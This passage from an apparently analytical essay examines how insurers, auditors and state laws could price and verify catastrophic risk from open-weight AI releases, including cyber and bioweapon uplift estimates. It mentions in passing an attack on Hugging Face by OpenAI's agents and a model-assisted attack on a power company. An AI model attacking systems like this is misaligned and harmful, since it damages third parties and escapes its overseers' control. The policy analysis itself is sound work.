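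Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods and other products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust its mark. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that it earned its authority while answering to them. He thinks testing paid for by manufacturers still works because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they want honest tests. But most victims of an attack carried out with an AI model are not the developer's customers. He prefers the example of car insurers, who pay claims and also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to rate cars.

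Weil would therefore have the insurer do the verification. An insurer loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low, and loses the customer if it sets it too high. It could hire the same specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO), or pay an independent firm, which would then answer to a company with money at stake. The government would need to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

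Weil is persuasive on who should choose the tester. Taking that choice away from the developer would also prevent the selective reporting described above. It is less clear that having its own capital at risk will keep an insurer honest when losses are rare. Suppose a release has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, so expected claims are $10 million a year. A careful insurer charges $15 million. A competitor uses an easier test, charges $7 million and wins the business. The competitor has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim on that release, and would collect $70 million in that time. By the time a claim arrives, the managers who chose the easier test may have left.

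Weil accepts a version of this objection for the most extreme catastrophes. An insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. But private insurers could pay the $1 billion claim in the example, so underpricing can last for years even within what Weil calls the insurable layer. The disclosure rules he proposes for extreme risks seem just as necessary there.

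An insurer also loses money only on harm that leads to a claim. If victims can't show which open-weight model an attacker used, the model's insurer has little reason to pay for a demanding test, however dangerous the model is. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for open-weight models if the policy has attribution rules like those discussed earlier.

A more practical problem is whether underwriters have the expertise to judge AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest underwriters are too optimistic. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify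 customers' security.

Some insurers already test AI products or make testing a condition of cover. Munich Re has itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter, and its named policyholders have included the voice company ElevenLabs since February 2026. But testing a mortgage-screening tool is a much narrower job than finding out whether a retrained model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the policies CSIS describes in this market have limits of at most $50 million.

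For an open-weight release, the insurer should probably choose the testers from government-licensed firms and recover the cost through the premium. Licensing would screen for competence, and letting the insurer choose would keep the developer from shopping for a generous result. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests, which would help expose insurers that compete by being lenient. The developer's own results would still help the testers decide where to look, but they shouldn't earn a discount by themselves.

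### Testing models that outsiders can't reach

Gallagher Re's report mainly covers restricted models such as Mythos. Gallagher Re argues that if independent evaluators can't test such models, insurers will have to charge for their uncertainty instead of the actual risk, and premiums will rise or cover will shrink. Pocock warns that insurers might then treat a developer's size and brand as a sign of safety, and increasingly insure the same few models.

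The UK government's AI Security Institute, an independent tester, was able to test Mythos in April 2026 despite the restrictions on access. It found that the model performed strongly on offensive cyber tasks, and later found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same tests. An insurer could have learned something useful about Mythos from those results without using the model, but it couldn't have learned how the model fails in other settings.

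Open weights solve much of this access problem, because an insurer can run its own tests without telling the developer what they contain. It can also write new questions after the release, which can't have been in the training data because the published file doesn't change. If the developer submitted false scores, anyone with enough computing power can find out by repeating the tests on the same file. The policy could then require the developer to repay its discount and pay a penalty, which would discourage cheating.

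But these advantages come only after the developer has made its most important decision, to publish the weights, and can no longer reverse it. Before release, outsiders have no more access to an open-weight model than to any other unreleased model, so the insurer has to obtain access by contract. It should require the developer to give testers the full weights, because access through a chat service would not let them try all the alterations an attacker could make. The testers would also need strong security, since a leak from their computers would amount to an uninsured release.

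Some tests have to remain secret even when the model's weights are public. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that would help a person build one, and government scientists may know of methods or vulnerabilities they can't disclose. Governments could run these tests themselves and give insurers a summary score without revealing the questions. For example, an insurer might learn that the most dangerous altered version of the model came close to an agreed danger level, along with the uncertainty range, the date and the digital fingerprint of the weights.

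This would give insurers evidence they couldn't obtain on their own, and it would keep the questions out of future training data. However, neither the insurer nor the developer could check whether the tasks were faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified. A developer charged a much higher premium could reasonably complain if it couldn't see why. A second group of cleared experts could review the tests and hear appeals, though the public would still have to trust their judgment.

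Developers can learn something about a secret test even from summary scores. If a developer could submit fifty slightly different versions of a model, it could keep whichever scored best without making the model safer. The government should therefore limit the number of submissions and report every result to the insurer. It should also give a range or several grades instead of a pass or fail, because a single pass mark would encourage developers to aim just below the danger level.

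### What the audit laws require

Of the three states with laws on frontier developers (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS says that New York requires audits too, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the Illinois requirement as unique. Illinois enacted the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

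The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ from the signed act, applies the audit to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The bill's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, so publishing the weights would count.

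Under this text, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. A developer could set its danger thresholds too high, follow its framework perfectly and pass. The audit is also annual, so it might take place months after a release. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude an attack like the one on the power company, in which a person directs the model.

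CSIS criticises the Illinois law for not licensing auditors or setting standards for their independence, and warns that developers will pick their own reviewers and file the paperwork. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS research. The criticism about independence seems overstated because the law has rules on financial interests and payment. But those rules don't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor, which is Weil's main concern.

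California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, creates a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) that developers aren't required to use. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the application requirements and selection criteria for IVOs. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

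SB 813 became law without the liability shield for developers that Weil's July essay criticised, but it still lets developers choose and pay their assessors. The essay had treated the bill as failed. A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit or take on work where a financial or business relationship would impair their independence.

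Connecticut will begin a voluntary pilot on July 1, 2027, which Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes as a four-year project. According to CSIS, the state may license up to five IVOs, which will develop technical criteria and check AI systems against outcomes the state sets. Companies whose systems pass will get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court, according to Fathom, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) also requires a separate state working group to report by February 1, 2027 on matters including the laws that create IVOs. For open-weight models, an insurer could learn little from a seal about altered copies unless the IVO had tested those too.

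Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, would offer a stronger legal reward. Verification would create a presumption against liability for the kinds of harm the IVO had checked. A victim could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the IVO, or the developer's concealment of a serious risk it discovered later. This could lower a developer's premium even if the model was no safer, because fewer victims would win their cases.

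The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Weil thinks the bill provides most of the structure his plan needs, and suggests amending it to link verification to compulsory insurance.

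## Turning test results into a premium

To set a premium, an insurer needs the probability of a covered event and the amount it would then pay, but a test produces only a score. Suppose a model finds the mistake in 60% of a set of laboratory procedures. Before that score can affect the price, somebody has to estimate how many people want to release a virus, how many of them would use this model, how many would succeed with its help, and what the damage would cost. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skill leave out many real-world complexities, so a near-perfect score is hard to interpret.

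Property insurers charge less in communities that score higher for fire protection. Trout and colleagues describe the scoring schedule, which descends from one of 1915 and gives each community up to 105.5 points for its fire service, water supply and emergency communications. Insurers can compare these scores with records of the fires that follow. An insurer of AI catastrophes has no such records, so it must get its probabilities from simulations, expert surveys or the prices investors demand.

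### A formula for AI agents

For businesses that run AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose this schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two terms adjust the price for the system's design and the customer's line of business. The accumulation loading allows for the chance that many customers will claim at once.

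Here is the formula with invented numbers. A bank's agent handles 5 million requests a year. Tests suggest one costly mistake per 100,000 requests, at an average cost of $20,000, so the expected loss is $1 million. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, then adds 50% to the result because mistakes in banking are expensive, then adds another 25% to that for accumulation, which brings the total to $1.5 million. To make a profit of 20% of the premium, the insurer charges $1.875 million.

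Estimates of severity would come partly from incident records and partly from red teaming, in which testers try to break the system and see how much damage they can do. Estimates of probability would come from simulations of normal use. Trout and colleagues think these tests could be better than claims records in one respect, because AI changes so fast that the records would describe older systems.

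The formula suits agents because every request carries a small chance of a mistake, so losses rise with use. Losses from a catastrophic attack with downloaded weights don't rise with use in the same way.

| Term | Deployed agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents and red teaming | The policy limit for the insurer, possibly far more for the victims |
| Probability | Failure rate in simulated normal use | Depends on who attacks and how |
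| Exposure | Volume of use, from the provider's records | Nobody can measure it, and it is the wrong quantity |
| System features | Human approval, filters, access limits | Only what survives in the weights, such as filtered training data |
| Sector | The customer's business | Whatever target the attacker picks |
| Accumulation | One fault affecting many customers | Many attacks using one release, or several similar releases |

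Even perfect usage records would help the insurer of an open-weight model very little. Ten million students using the model for homework would hardly change the chance of an attack on a power grid, but one skilled criminal group using it could raise that chance a lot. The insurer would need to estimate how many groups would attempt such an attack, and how often, instead of relying on the volume of use.

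Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the six terms could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 64. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the result would still typically be wrong by more than a factor of five. An insurer of banking agents can correct its estimates each year as claims come in, but a catastrophe insurer might have to wait decades before it can correct its own.

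### Asking experts what a hacking score means

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to turn scores on Cybench into probabilities. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted emails to get into a large company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts considered only the malware step. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group had a 25% chance of completing that step without AI.

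The experts saw five exercises of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest humans between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. They put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else in the attack changed, a rise from 25% to 35% would increase expected damage by 40%, and a rise from 25% to 65% would multiply it by 2.6.

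Seven experts finished the pilot's two-hour workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought real malware work was much messier than the exercises. On an exercise that had taken the fastest humans about two hours, the first group's final estimates ran from 32% to 45%, while both experts in the second group said 30%. Measured from the 25% baseline, the highest estimate implies four times as much help from the model as the lowest. A surcharge could therefore depend heavily on which experts the insurer hired.

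The experts in the pilot had to assume that attackers already had full access to the model's abilities. That assumption suits open weights well, so an insurer would have to adjust the experts' estimates for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

Later in 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues) modelled nine complete attack scenarios, including the disruption of infrastructure. It calculated the expected yearly cost of each, which is what an insurer needs, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first two factors replace the usage figures that an open-weight developer can't supply.

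Nine experts made the estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts made them for all nine scenarios. The researchers then simulated how much the total could vary by drawing repeatedly from each estimator's range of answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. All four factors contributed across the scenarios. Because the factors are multiplied together, expected damage would almost quadruple if AI raised each one by 40%.

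The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more as the exercises got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which a catastrophe insurer most needs to price. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. An underwriter could still use the four factors to find out why two experts disagree about a release, since resolving a dispute over the number of attackers requires different evidence from resolving one over the model's abilities.

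The method is also laborious. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that a scenario often has tens of quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability. With thirty quantities, each expert would have to make 150 estimates and then revise them after a discussion.

### Forecasting epidemics

The closest thing to a price list for biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

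If every extra epidemic led to a full claim on a single $1 billion policy, that rise of 1.2 percentage points would add $12 million a year to the policy's expected claims. The survey doesn't cover how to divide the risk among similar models, so the insurer would have to do that itself.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, and required developers to keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Only the screening could reduce the risk from an open-weight model, so its insurer shouldn't apply the whole reduction.

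Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the median expert's reasoning, the risk should have risen to 1.5%. But in a later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. That survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, they suggest that an insurer shouldn't write a conditional forecast into a policy as a fixed rate.

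Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 participants to predict the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and the generalist forecasters were closest, with 16%. The groups were small, but insurers choosing a panel might therefore want people with good forecasting records as well as specialists.

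The participants then forecast the yearly outbreak risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if 50% of participants succeeded. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk, so by these forecasts, a premium proportional to the trial result would overcharge the more capable model.

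*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, estimates both the probability and the cost of an attack. It considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. GovAI's web page for the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion in harm. On a $1 billion policy, the report's figures add $8.5 million to expected yearly claims, and the web page's figures add $5 million.

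### A state fee based on a survey

Trout proposes a compulsory government fee for risks that no insurer could cover. Developers would pay it for every training run above a set amount of computing power. To set the fee, a government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and independent experts, insurers and developers would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey.

Getting honest answers about events that may never happen is difficult. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

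Suppose respondents expect 10% of the group to put the yearly risk above 1%, but 25% do. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 25/10, or about 0.92. If they expect 60% to put the risk below 0.1% and only 45% do, that answer scores about −0.29. The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it is more widespread than others do, so their honest answer has the best chance of being more common than the group predicted. Honest answers score best as long as respondents expect most of the others to be honest too.

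A developer has a reason to understate the risk, since a low estimate reduces its fee. Trout suggests making the survey rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that they affect only its competitors' fees. He would also have independent experts heavily outnumber developers, fine anyone who colludes, and reward whistleblowers. One advantage is that a developer could share what its private test results imply about risk without revealing the results.

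However, the method rewards experts for answering honestly, and they can do so and still be badly wrong. The virologists who expected 40% of novices to succeed presumably believed it. The fee would also need changes to work for open weights. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators once paid, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave no reward for running it carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If nothing else affected the fee, two developers using the same computing power would pay the same, even if only one of them published its weights. The survey would have to ask about open and closed release separately and show respondents the test results for altered versions of the model.

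### The price investors would charge

AI Frontiers proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would work like a credit rating for safety. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices and controls. The developer would pay investors in its catastrophe bond a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score.

For open weights, the index should score the release as well as the developer. If it scored only the developer, a company that improved its security and management a year after publishing a dangerous model would pay a lower surcharge, even though every downloaded copy was as dangerous as before.

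AI Frontiers also estimates that investors would charge the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of it as compensation for the risk. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for unfamiliar risks. For AI, the article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year and a multiple of 4 to 6, so the developer would pay 10–14% a year, or $100 million to $140 million for $1 billion of cover.

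Investors also care how uncertain the risk is. Suppose they think of a model's effect on the world as a single number *Z*, where negative values are harmful, and the bond pays out if *Z* falls to a threshold τ or below. If *Z* follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean μ and spread *s*, the chance of a payout is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/*s*))

With a mean of 0, a threshold of −10 and a spread of 2, *p* is 0.67%. If better testing narrows the spread to 1.5 without changing the mean, *p* falls to 0.13%. If a safe investment returns *r*, an investor who is indifferent to risk will want the bond to return *r*/(1 − *p*), and a cautious investor will want more. The developer therefore pays less because investors know more, even though the test results contained nothing reassuring. Publishing the weights should narrow the spread for the original model, but may not for versions that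 others alter. The numbers also depend on the shape of the distribution, and extreme harm may be more likely than a bell curve implies.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer buys a one-year policy with a limit of $1 billion, which pays either nothing or the whole limit. After poor test results, the insurer puts the yearly probability of a payout at 0.5%. After good results, it puts it at 0.05%. Running costs and profit take 20% of the premium, so

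premium = (expected loss + capital charge) ÷ (1 − 0.20)

The expected loss is $5 million after poor test results and $0.5 million after good ones. Investors want an 8% annual return on the money held to pay claims. If the insurer holds the whole $1 billion, the capital charge is $80 million a year. If it can hold only a fifth because it expects to get the rest elsewhere, the charge is $16 million.

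| Capital held | Premium after poor results | Premium after good results | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $106.3 million | $100.6 million | 5% |
| $200 million | $26.3 million | $20.6 million | 21% |

A tenfold fall in risk saves the developer $5.6 million a year in both cases. The percentages differ only because the capital charge, which doesn't depend on the test results, makes up most of the higher premiums. A model with no risk would get a discount of only 6% if the insurer charged for holding the whole limit, or 24% if it charged for holding a fifth.

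Other lines of insurance offer larger discounts than the 21% in the example. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. To offer a 40% discount for the same tenfold fall in risk, the insurer could hold only about $78 million against the $1 billion it promises to pay.

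The saving is also small compared with the harm avoided. If the event does $100 billion of harm, the safer model reduces expected harm by $450 million a year, but the premium falls by only $5.6 million. The developer saves little more than one cent for each dollar of expected harm it prevents, because the insurer pays only the first $1 billion. If a better safeguard would produce the good results for $10 million a year, it would be well worth it for society, but a developer looking only at its premium would turn it down.

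The premium could still strongly affect whether developers publish. At $100 million a year, a university or start-up with a harmless model would have to keep it closed, while a rich company could publish a much more dangerous one for 6% more. The insurer's power to refuse cover may therefore matter more than its discounts. A developer that can't publish without insurance has a strong reason to reach the minimum standard, but little financial reason to go beyond it.

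AI Frontiers' pricing method produces a much bigger discount from the same probabilities, because the investors' compensation is proportional to the expected loss. With a multiple of 5, cover would cost $30 million a year after poor results and $3 million after good ones, a discount of 90%. But investors would be risking $1 billion for $3 million a year based on a test. If the true probability were still 0.5%, their payouts would average $5 million a year. They would probably insist on a minimum payment, and if it were $20 million, the discount would shrink to 33%.

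### If the probability is wrong

The probability is the least certain number in the example. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for a human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Those forecasts cover every cause of such an outbreak worldwide rather than the risk from a single model, but they show how far informed people can disagree. The table applies that range to the example and adds a much more pessimistic case.

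| Yearly probability | Premium, $1 billion held | Premium, $200 million held | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $100.1 million | $20.1 million | $5 million |
| 0.05% | $100.6 million | $20.6 million | $50 million |
| 0.5% | $106.3 million | $26.3 million | $500 million |
| 1% | $112.5 million | $32.5 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | $162.5 million | $82.5 million | $5 billion |

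If the insurer holds capital equal to the whole limit, a 200-fold change in probability moves the premium by only 12%. The capital charge then protects the insurer from most mistakes in the test, but the developer has little incentive to improve because even a perfect test would barely change the premium. If the insurer holds a fifth of that capital, the same change in probability moves the premium by 62%, which gives the developer more reason to improve but means the insurer loses more if the test is wrong.

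An insurer could also base the amount of capital it holds on the test results. If it held the full $1 billion limit after poor results and a fifth of it after good ones, the premium would fall from $106.3 million to $20.6 million, an 81% discount that a developer would take seriously. But the insurer would owe $1 billion after an attack regardless of the test results, so it could justify holding less only if it had another reliable source for the remaining $800 million.

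### Pricing ten years at once

A developer buying a fixed-term policy would pay for the whole term in advance. Ten yearly expected losses of $5 million, discounted at 5% a year, come to about $38.6 million at release. The exact figure is slightly lower, about $37.8 million, because a policy with a single limit can pay out only once. After good test results, the ten-year expected loss is about $3.9 million.

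With the allowance for running costs and profit, good results would save the developer about $43 million when it decides whether to publish. Ten annual savings of $5.6 million are worth the same in today's money, but only to a developer that expects to stay in business. A single price at release makes a lasting safeguard much more attractive, because a developer that wouldn't spend $30 million on filtering its training data to save $5.6 million on a one-year policy would spend it to save $43 million.

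The capital charge also runs for ten years. If the insurer held capital equal to the whole limit throughout, the premium at release would be about $820 million after poor results and $777 million after good ones. A developer with that much money would do better to put $1 billion in safe investments and pay any victims itself. If the insurer held only a fifth of that capital, the premiums would be about $203 million and $159 million.

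These sums assume that the probability stays the same for ten years, which is unlikely. If it starts at 0.5% and halves every year as newer models overtake the insured one, the ten-year expected loss is about $9 million. If better methods of attack raise it by 20% a year instead, the expected loss is about $93 million. No test on release day can show which estimate is more accurate, so the insurer would have to base its choice on how the risk from earlier open models changed over time.

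### Charging for harm above the limit

A government fee could supply most of the incentive missing from the premium. In the example, $99 billion of the harm lies above the policy limit. A yearly fee equal to the expected value of that harm would be $495 million after poor results and $49.5 million after good ones. Together, the premium and the fee would make the developer pay for almost all of the difference in expected harm. Trout compares such a scheme, if well designed, to a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. Trout also warns that a badly designed scheme would create severe moral hazard.

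The fee includes no capital charge to dampen errors in the estimated probability, so it depends entirely on that estimate. At 0.005% it would be about $5 million a year, and at 1% it would be $990 million. A legislature that used the median forecast might set the fee too low to deter a dangerous release or high enough to stop a harmless one. It could start by charging a small fraction of the estimated fee and raise it as forecasters build a record on questions that resolve sooner, such as the results of the next laboratory trial. Even a tenth of the fee would save the developer in the example about $45 million a year for good test results, eight times as much as the insurance discount.

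## Finding the capital to pay a catastrophic claim

A premium based on test results helps victims only if somebody can pay the claim. The attack on the power company caused $3 billion of losses, and an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost thousands of times as much.

### What insurers sell now

Part of the money would come from the victims' own insurance. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access and malicious code whether a person or an AI agent is responsible, and insurers haven't yet widely added AI exclusions to them. The article is about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the same reasoning applies when a criminal uses a model. The power company could therefore claim for some of its losses, unless its policy excluded attacks on critical infrastructure or its insurer blamed the attack on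 a foreign state. Most of the families left without heating would have no such policy.

The developer's general liability policy is less reliable. Most AI risk falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and many American insurers are now preparing to remove it. Leung and colleagues list two standard generative AI exclusions from the insurance data company Verisk, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. Insurers have been able to add such exclusions to general liability policies since January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own versions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these forms. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law.

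An insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to any policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output would probably rule out payment for the attack on the power company, even though a person directed it, but one that applied only to claims "for" AI output might not. A developer could still have silent cover today, but its insurer charged nothing for the risk and can exclude it at the next renewal.

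Insurers also sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Munich Re has insured customers against declining model performance since 2018. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy becomes available on January 1, 2027, and may cover claims for injury and property damage. These products are mostly for businesses that use AI rather than developers that give away weights. A developer would also need twenty $50 million policies to reach $1 billion in coverage.

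Even the largest developers have little insurance. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a tenth of the loss from the power company attack. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

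Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review quotes another warning that Anthropic may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

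Companies preparing to sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't measure what insurers could pay, though they do fit with what people in the industry believe. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers may absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't easily price a model provider's mistake that hits many customers at once.

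### A tower of cover

Large companies usually buy insurance in layers, which together are called a tower. Each layer pays only when a loss exceeds the combined limits of the layers below it. Trout and colleagues sketch a tower for frontier AI but don't specify the size of each layer, so the sizes below are invented. In this example, private money covers losses up to $50 billion, where their societal-scale band begins, and the developer itself can pay only the first $100 million.

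| Billions of dollars | Size of layer | Pays after a $3 billion loss | Pays after a $30 billion loss | Pays after a $150 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's retention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Private insurers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Industry mutual | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival developers | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| The state | No fixed limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |

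Only the bottom three layers are needed to cover the power company attack, shown in the $3 billion column. For a loss the size of September 11, shown in the last column, the state pays two-thirds and rival developers pay another $40 billion, none of which they have set aside. At most $10 billion, less than 7% of the loss, comes from money already held to pay such claims.

### The developer and its insurers

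The retention is the part of each loss that the developer bears itself. The developer pays no premium for this part but has to keep money idle to cover it. At the 8% return that investors wanted in the earlier pricing example, keeping $100 million ready costs $8 million a year.

A leading developer could retain far more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi quotes the prospectus as showing $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents on June 30, 2026, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Anthropic keeps its models closed, but a publisher of open weights with that much money could cover the losses from the power company attack with just over 2% of it.

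However, the money may be gone by the time a claim arrives. thezvi also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. An attack using downloaded weights could come at any time in those years. A law that relied on a developer's own wealth would therefore have to require the developer to put the retention into a trust that its other creditors can't reach.

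Private insurers pay the next $1 billion. In the earlier example, they charged between $20.6 million and $106.3 million a year for this, depending mostly on how much capital they had to hold. The lower prices are possible only with help from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can keep one pool of money for both Florida hurricanes and AI catastrophes, because the two will rarely happen in the same year. This works less well if an AI catastrophe also produces claims on thousands of ordinary policies with silent coverage, since the reinsurer may have reinsured many of those too.

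Insurers may also leave the market after the first large claim. Trout and colleagues write that insurers excluded terrorism from their policies after September 11. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, so commercial flights and major construction projects stopped. Deaths and property damage accounted for only about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in losses, and most of the total was blamed on consumer fear.

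If insurers similarly withdrew from AI and the law required cover before release, nobody could publish new open weights until insurers returned, even weights that were harmless or useful for defence. But the copies already in circulation, including the one that caused the catastrophe, would keep running.

### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Trout and colleagues propose one for frontier developers because they don't expect conventional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money. They base the proposal on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that they consider critical to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. NEIL also works with conventional insurers and draws on their expertise.

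A mutual of ten developers, each paying in $100 million a year, would need almost four years to collect the $3.9 billion in the example. If each developer had a 0.5% chance per year of causing a loss large enough to reach the mutual, there would be about an 18% chance of a claim before the fund was full. The members could instead promise to pay $390 million each when a claim arrives. The full amount would then be available from the first day, but only if every member could still pay.

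A mutual with so few members also can't rely on risk pooling as a fire insurer with 10,000 houses can. With ten members, it will have no claims in most years and then one that uses up all its capital. It is closer to a joint savings account, which the members would have to refill after a claim while deciding whether to stay in the mutual.

### Catastrophe bonds

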